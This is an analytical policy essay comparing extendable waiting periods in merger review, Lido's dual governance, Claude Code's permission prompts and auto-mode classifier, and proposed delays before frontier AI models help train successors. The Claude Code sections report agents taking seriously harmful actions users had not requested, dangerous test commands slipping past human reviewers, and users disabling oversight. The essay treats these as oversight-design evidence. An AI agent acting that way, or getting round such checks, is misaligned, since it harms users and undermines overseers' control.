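Filing fees would discourage flooding, but a fee that deters a rich company would shut out a poor one. Naito proposes a submission limit for each person whose identity the office has checked. Anyone who exceeds the limit would wait longer instead of paying. In Naito's simulations, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. If applicants learn to get round the limit within about six years, most of the benefit disappears.

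Applicants often learn what triggers an extension and change their filings to avoid it. When the European Patent Office began charging for long lists of claims in 2008, the number of claims per application fell, but the patents were as broad as before. A merger agency that always extended the waiting period for deals between direct competitors would soon receive filings that described the companies as operating in different markets. A vague trigger for extensions is harder to avoid, but it also gives applicants less to appeal against.

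### Whether a predictable wait is worth more

Companies find it hard to arrange loans, keep staff and fix a closing date when the wait may last 30 days or 300. Wu (2025) quotes a court on the burden of planning around a decision that an agency might or might not make. Some would therefore prefer a fixed wait even if it suited fewer cases.

On the merger figures, a company that cares only about its average wait would accept a fixed wait of up to 35.7 days instead of an extendable one with a 2 percent chance of lasting 300. A company so averse to uncertainty that it would double its expected wait to avoid it would accept up to 71 days. Neither wait is long enough for an investigation that takes 300 days. A fixed 300-day wait would be predictable, but it would turn a small risk of a ten-month delay into a certainty.

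Much of the uncertainty under the merger rule also ends early, because the companies know by day 30 whether they face a long review. The objection is a good one where the reviewer can pause the clock repeatedly or for as long as it likes, but a cap on the total delay and a single early decision on whether to extend would answer most of it.

Deadlines do not always make timing more predictable, either. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, no approvals come immediately after a deadline, so approval times split into an early group and a late one. Suppose four drugs would take 10, 11, 12 and 13 months to review without a deadline. A deadline at month 10 might move the first three to months 8, 9 and 10 and leave the last at 13. The average review time falls from 11.5 months to 10, but the gap between the quickest and slowest reviews widens from three months to five.

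A fixed wait is better if the first look identifies harmful deals no better than chance. If the agencies had picked their 41 deals at random, they would have caught about two of the 97 supposedly harmful ones, and each catch would have taken about 5,500 deal-days of delay instead of 270.

Applicants may care even more about whether the answer is final. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator who can block a project at the start or let it begin, learn its effects and then undo it at a cost. The regulator should block a project it expects to be harmful if the cost of undoing it is high, but can do better by allowing it if that cost is low, because it can stop the project if the effects turn out to be harmful.

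The power to reopen a decision can also deter good projects. Suppose a project would last five years and earn its company $3 million a year. There is a 60 percent chance that it benefits the public by $10 million a year, profits included, and a 40 percent chance that it does $10 million of harm a year. Its effect becomes known after the first year, and undoing the project then costs the company $30 million. A regulator who learns that the project is harmful will undo it, because that costs less than the $40 million of harm it would do over the next four years. The company can therefore expect to earn $3 million in the first year and $7.2 million in the later years, less $12 million in expected reversal costs. Because this is a loss of $1.8 million, the company does not start the project.

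If the regulator could promise not to reopen the case, the company would go ahead, and the public could expect to gain $10 million over the five years. The promise is worth making even though it would leave a harmful project running four times in ten. This supports Wilson's complaint about the FTC's warning letters of 2021.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also find that the threat of reversal can lead a company to behave better. But a company can protect itself by making its project harder to undo, as Facebook may have done by integrating WhatsApp into its other services. In the example, if the company could push the cost of undoing above $40 million, the regulator would leave even a harmful project alone. The more easily companies can do this, the more the regulator has to decide before the project starts.

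## Extendable delays for AI systems and other software

A program can enforce a waiting period without an official by not executing an instruction until the time is up. One elaborate waiting period protects customers of Lido, a service for owners of ether, the currency of the Ethereum computer network. Owners can earn a return by locking up ether as a deposit that helps secure the network. Lido does this for them and gives them a token, stETH, that represents the deposit. Holders of a different token, LDO, rather than the depositors, vote on changes to Lido's software, and a bad vote could put the deposits at risk.

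### A delay that grows with the protest

In June 2025, holders of Lido's LDO token voted to let depositors delay their decisions. MEXC's *Lido DAO approves proposal to introduce dual governance model* dates the approval to 30 June and the planned launch to 4 July.

According to Lido's *Dual Governance 101*, a decision that LDO holders have approved waits four days. If depositors lock up 1 percent of all stETH in protest, the wait grows by five days. It keeps growing as they lock up more, up to 45 extra days at 10 percent. During the wait, LDO holders can cancel the decision.

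Under Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, once protesters have locked 10 percent of all stETH, they leave together in a "rage quit". No decision can then take effect until they have turned all their locked stETH back into ether. The delay mainly gives them time to withdraw. Depositors have to queue for their ether, so a fixed window that is long enough in a quiet week might be too short in a panic. Merger law cannot rely on people leaving in this way, since a fruit grower who needs Carrow's pump has no other supplier.

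Depositors do not have to give reasons for a protest, and its size decides the length of the delay, so nobody has to judge whether the grounds are good enough. But size is measured by the money deposited, not the number of people. Runtime Verification, a company that reviewed the design, valued Lido's deposits at $33 billion, and at that value a protest needs about $330 million to add any time. A small depositor who spots a dangerous change would have to persuade much larger depositors to join within four days.

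Unlike the White House's regulatory reviewers, protesters can also lose by delay. According to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*, they can take their tokens back after five hours, so a mild protest need only tie them up briefly. If the protest becomes a rage quit, anyone who has locked up a pending withdrawal must wait another 60 to 180 days to receive it.

That may not deter a rich attacker. Lido's *Dual Governance*, a note on the scheme's settings, considers a large holder who triggers one rage quit after another and so prevents LDO holders from carrying out any decision. In response, Lido let LDO holders raise the five-hour minimum to as much as 48 days. Runtime Verification proved that an ordinary protest has a maximum length, which depends on the largest share of stETH that joined it. The proof assumes nobody triggers a rage quit, so it does not cover this attack.

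It is unclear whether any protest has yet reached 1 percent. Before the launch, Hasu, a pseudonymous adviser quoted in Blockworks' *Lido gears up for Dual Governance*, said the scheme would reduce the risk from "any kind of governance attack". That is a reasonable reading of the design, but the absence of a protest that large would not confirm it, because depositors might have had nothing to protest about, or the threshold might be too high for them to reach.

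### Approving your own agent's requests

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, may need hundreds of decisions in a day, far more than Lido's voters make. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. The command stays blocked until the user answers, so a task that needs permission at midnight waits until morning.

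The user is therefore both the reviewer and the person who has to wait, which is a strong reason to click "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude's requests to run commands but reject 39 percent of its plans for whole tasks. People may be reading the plans and skimming the commands. The difference could also arise because most commands are harmless and a plan leaves more room for disagreement.

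An experiment in the same report is better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

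The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real programmer, so they may have been more careless. However, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But a catch rate of 17 percent when people are fresh is so low that these doubts do little to strengthen the case for human review of single commands.

Many users have turned off some or all review. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

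### Choosing which requests a person sees

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

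An automatic check that can hold an action for human review is close to an extendable clock. An ordinary action waits only as long as the check takes, while a suspicious one can wait for a person, with no limit on how long. The check takes none of the reviewer's time, so a growing number of cases doesn't overwhelm it as it would triage by hand.

The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and it did not get worse as sessions grew longer. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, and the other 110 got past both. Asking a person about every command as well would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943 and interrupted everyone all day.

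Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have given Claude different work in each, the sample covers only people who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm.

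The design depends on the automatic check, as merger review depends on the first thirty days, because a dangerous action that passes the check goes ahead at once, with no delay for anyone to extend. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives little reason to expect them to do this well when the changes appear as single commands, though the 39 percent rejection rate suggests they might do better with a whole plan.

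### A wait before a new model helps build the next

Some people want waiting periods for AI models. AI companies use their newest models to develop better ones, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At the extreme, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without people understanding or intervening.

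*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would make AI companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes the clause, under which the wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" and a "qualified agency" would have discretion to increase it substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies.

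Amodei's plan lets an official lengthen the wait, but the clause states no grounds for doing so and no cap. It also doesn't specify whether the agency would extend the wait for one worrying model or raise the general period for every company, and the word "initially" fits the second reading at least as well as the first. If the agency can only raise the general period, the rule is a fixed window of adjustable length, and officials with doubts about a particular model would need the separate power to block it that Amodei also proposes.

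The purpose also differs from that of a merger wait. Amodei compares the period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A merger wait is no longer needed once the reviewer has finished, and everyone benefits from an early answer. But a wait meant to slow things down has to run its full length even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

Anthropic has begun its own 14-day delay for new models, which Amodei has said may get longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments. The exemption is sensible, since Anthropic used its own models to find many of the 18,000 security problems it recently fixed. But some research makes a model both safer and more capable, and for now the company itself decides which work qualifies.

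A second delay at Anthropic is extendable in the ordinary sense. The company has postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and will postpone it further if it is not satisfied with its safety and security work by then. The ground for an extension is clear, but Anthropic wants to train the model and also judges whether its own work is sufficient.

### How much time the wait would buy

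Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, have estimated the effect using their model of how AI might speed up its own progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Length of the wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
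|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The wait applies to each new model, but the delays are shorter than one might expect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both are based on the same model. Lifland also calls it generous to assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company could avoid a rule about "significantly greater" abilities by improving its models in small steps.

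Amodei argued in September that slowing down by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that the proposal would delay superintelligence by much less than that. By their figures, each day of a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.6 days, and each further day, up to 60, adds about 1.9. If that rate continued beyond 60 days, a year's delay would require a wait of roughly six months for every model. For a delay that long, the agency's discretion to extend the wait would matter far more than its starting length.

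A six-month delay would be a serious competitive setback. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called even the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would hold back all the American companies together but not Chinese ones, which Amodei puts six to twelve months behind at most, so a year's delay could use up the whole lead.

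Amodei and his more worried critics disagree mainly about whether to pause. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and he would pause soon and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. The critics are right that a delay of two to four months will not solve a hard scientific problem. Whether a longer delay would help depends on China's response, which no model of AI progress can predict.

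Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughably short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would come between the start of runaway improvement and the most dangerous abilities. Waiting 14 days for each would total only 84 days, even if all research stopped during the waits.

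Other critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responding to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection is strong against the 14-day wait, which Anthropic can change when it likes. It is weaker against a legal wait run by an agency, because a rule for models that surpass the current best would burden the leading company most.

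Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested a rule with no waiting period, under which the company with the top model would agree not to use it for advanced AI research, while everyone else could (Willison, 2026). Howard does not want to slow AI down, and offered the rule as the safer choice for people who do. He argued that it would stop the frontier from advancing. But rivals with access to the best model could use it to overtake its maker, so the rule would probably move the lead between companies without slowing progress much.

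### An agency's discretion or a judge's order

Heads of several AI companies welcomed the September essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for the later proposals. Anthropic's own position also shifted over the year. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing and a power to block or revoke the use of a model. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, gave the government much less power.

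Anthropic's draft AI bill would have let officials act against a model only over an imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Officials would also have had to show that risk to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Critics said the bill would let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. By November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases, through a "well-defined administrative process".

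American merger officials also need a judge to stop a deal, but the companies must first go through a compulsory waiting period. Without such a wait, a court rule would put the government back in the position it had against El Paso, because the developer would gain from every month of litigation. The standard in the draft would also be harder to meet, since evidence that a model is dangerous may be incomplete until somebody has tested it for weeks.

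Letting an agency extend a waiting period on its own authority raises legal problems in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that limits on releasing a model openly would be a prior restraint, an official veto over speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts distrust. They think the Constitution probably does not protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, but does protect its algorithms. They also argue that an agency with flexible powers must act quickly. An agency that could extend a wait indefinitely without giving reasons would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. A ban on a company using a model for internal research may be easier to defend, because it does not stop the company from publishing anything.

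### Where the comparison with mergers fails

Parekh notes that Amodei used bank supervision as his precedent for putting evaluators inside AI companies. Merger review is a closer precedent for extendable waiting periods, and it fits new models better than it fits the actions of agents.

The plainest difference from merger control is the number of cases. A programmer whose agent asks for permission 100 times a day gets about as many requests in a month of working days as the merger agencies get notifications in a year, and has no staff to sort them. Only a few companies make frontier models, so an agency could examine each new model closely. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* discusses an earlier model bill that would have narrowed the work further by sorting AI systems into four levels of concern.

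The length of the wait relative to the activity it delays also varies widely. Thirty days is a small part of a merger that took months to arrange. An agent's command may run in a second, so holding each command for one minute would add 100 minutes to a day with 100 commands. A 90-day wait for a model falls in between, since it is about as long as the gap between leading American AI companies.

An AI developer, like a merging company, loses money by waiting, so it would also have a reason to hand over test results quickly. An AI agent loses nothing by waiting, but its user does. Unlike a merging company, the user can often turn off the review with a click.

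A merging company also has lawyers who certify its answers, and it may have to pay a penalty if the answers are false, as Amedisys did. A reviewer can question an AI agent and get a reply in seconds, but nobody can fine the agent for a wrong answer, and the user may understand the command less well than the agent does. Model developers have lawyers, but the lawyers may not know what a new model can do, because that is partly an open scientific question. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model will involve contested judgement under any procedure.

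As with drugs, extra time to review an AI system is useful only if it can bring new evidence. Unlike the FDA's reviewers, AI evaluators can run new tests on a finished model during the wait without putting patients at risk.

Finally, outsiders can see when a merger closes, but not whether researchers inside a company have begun using a new model on day 20 of a 60-day wait. Without evaluators inside the company or records open to inspection, an agency could keep extending the wait without knowing whether the company was complying.
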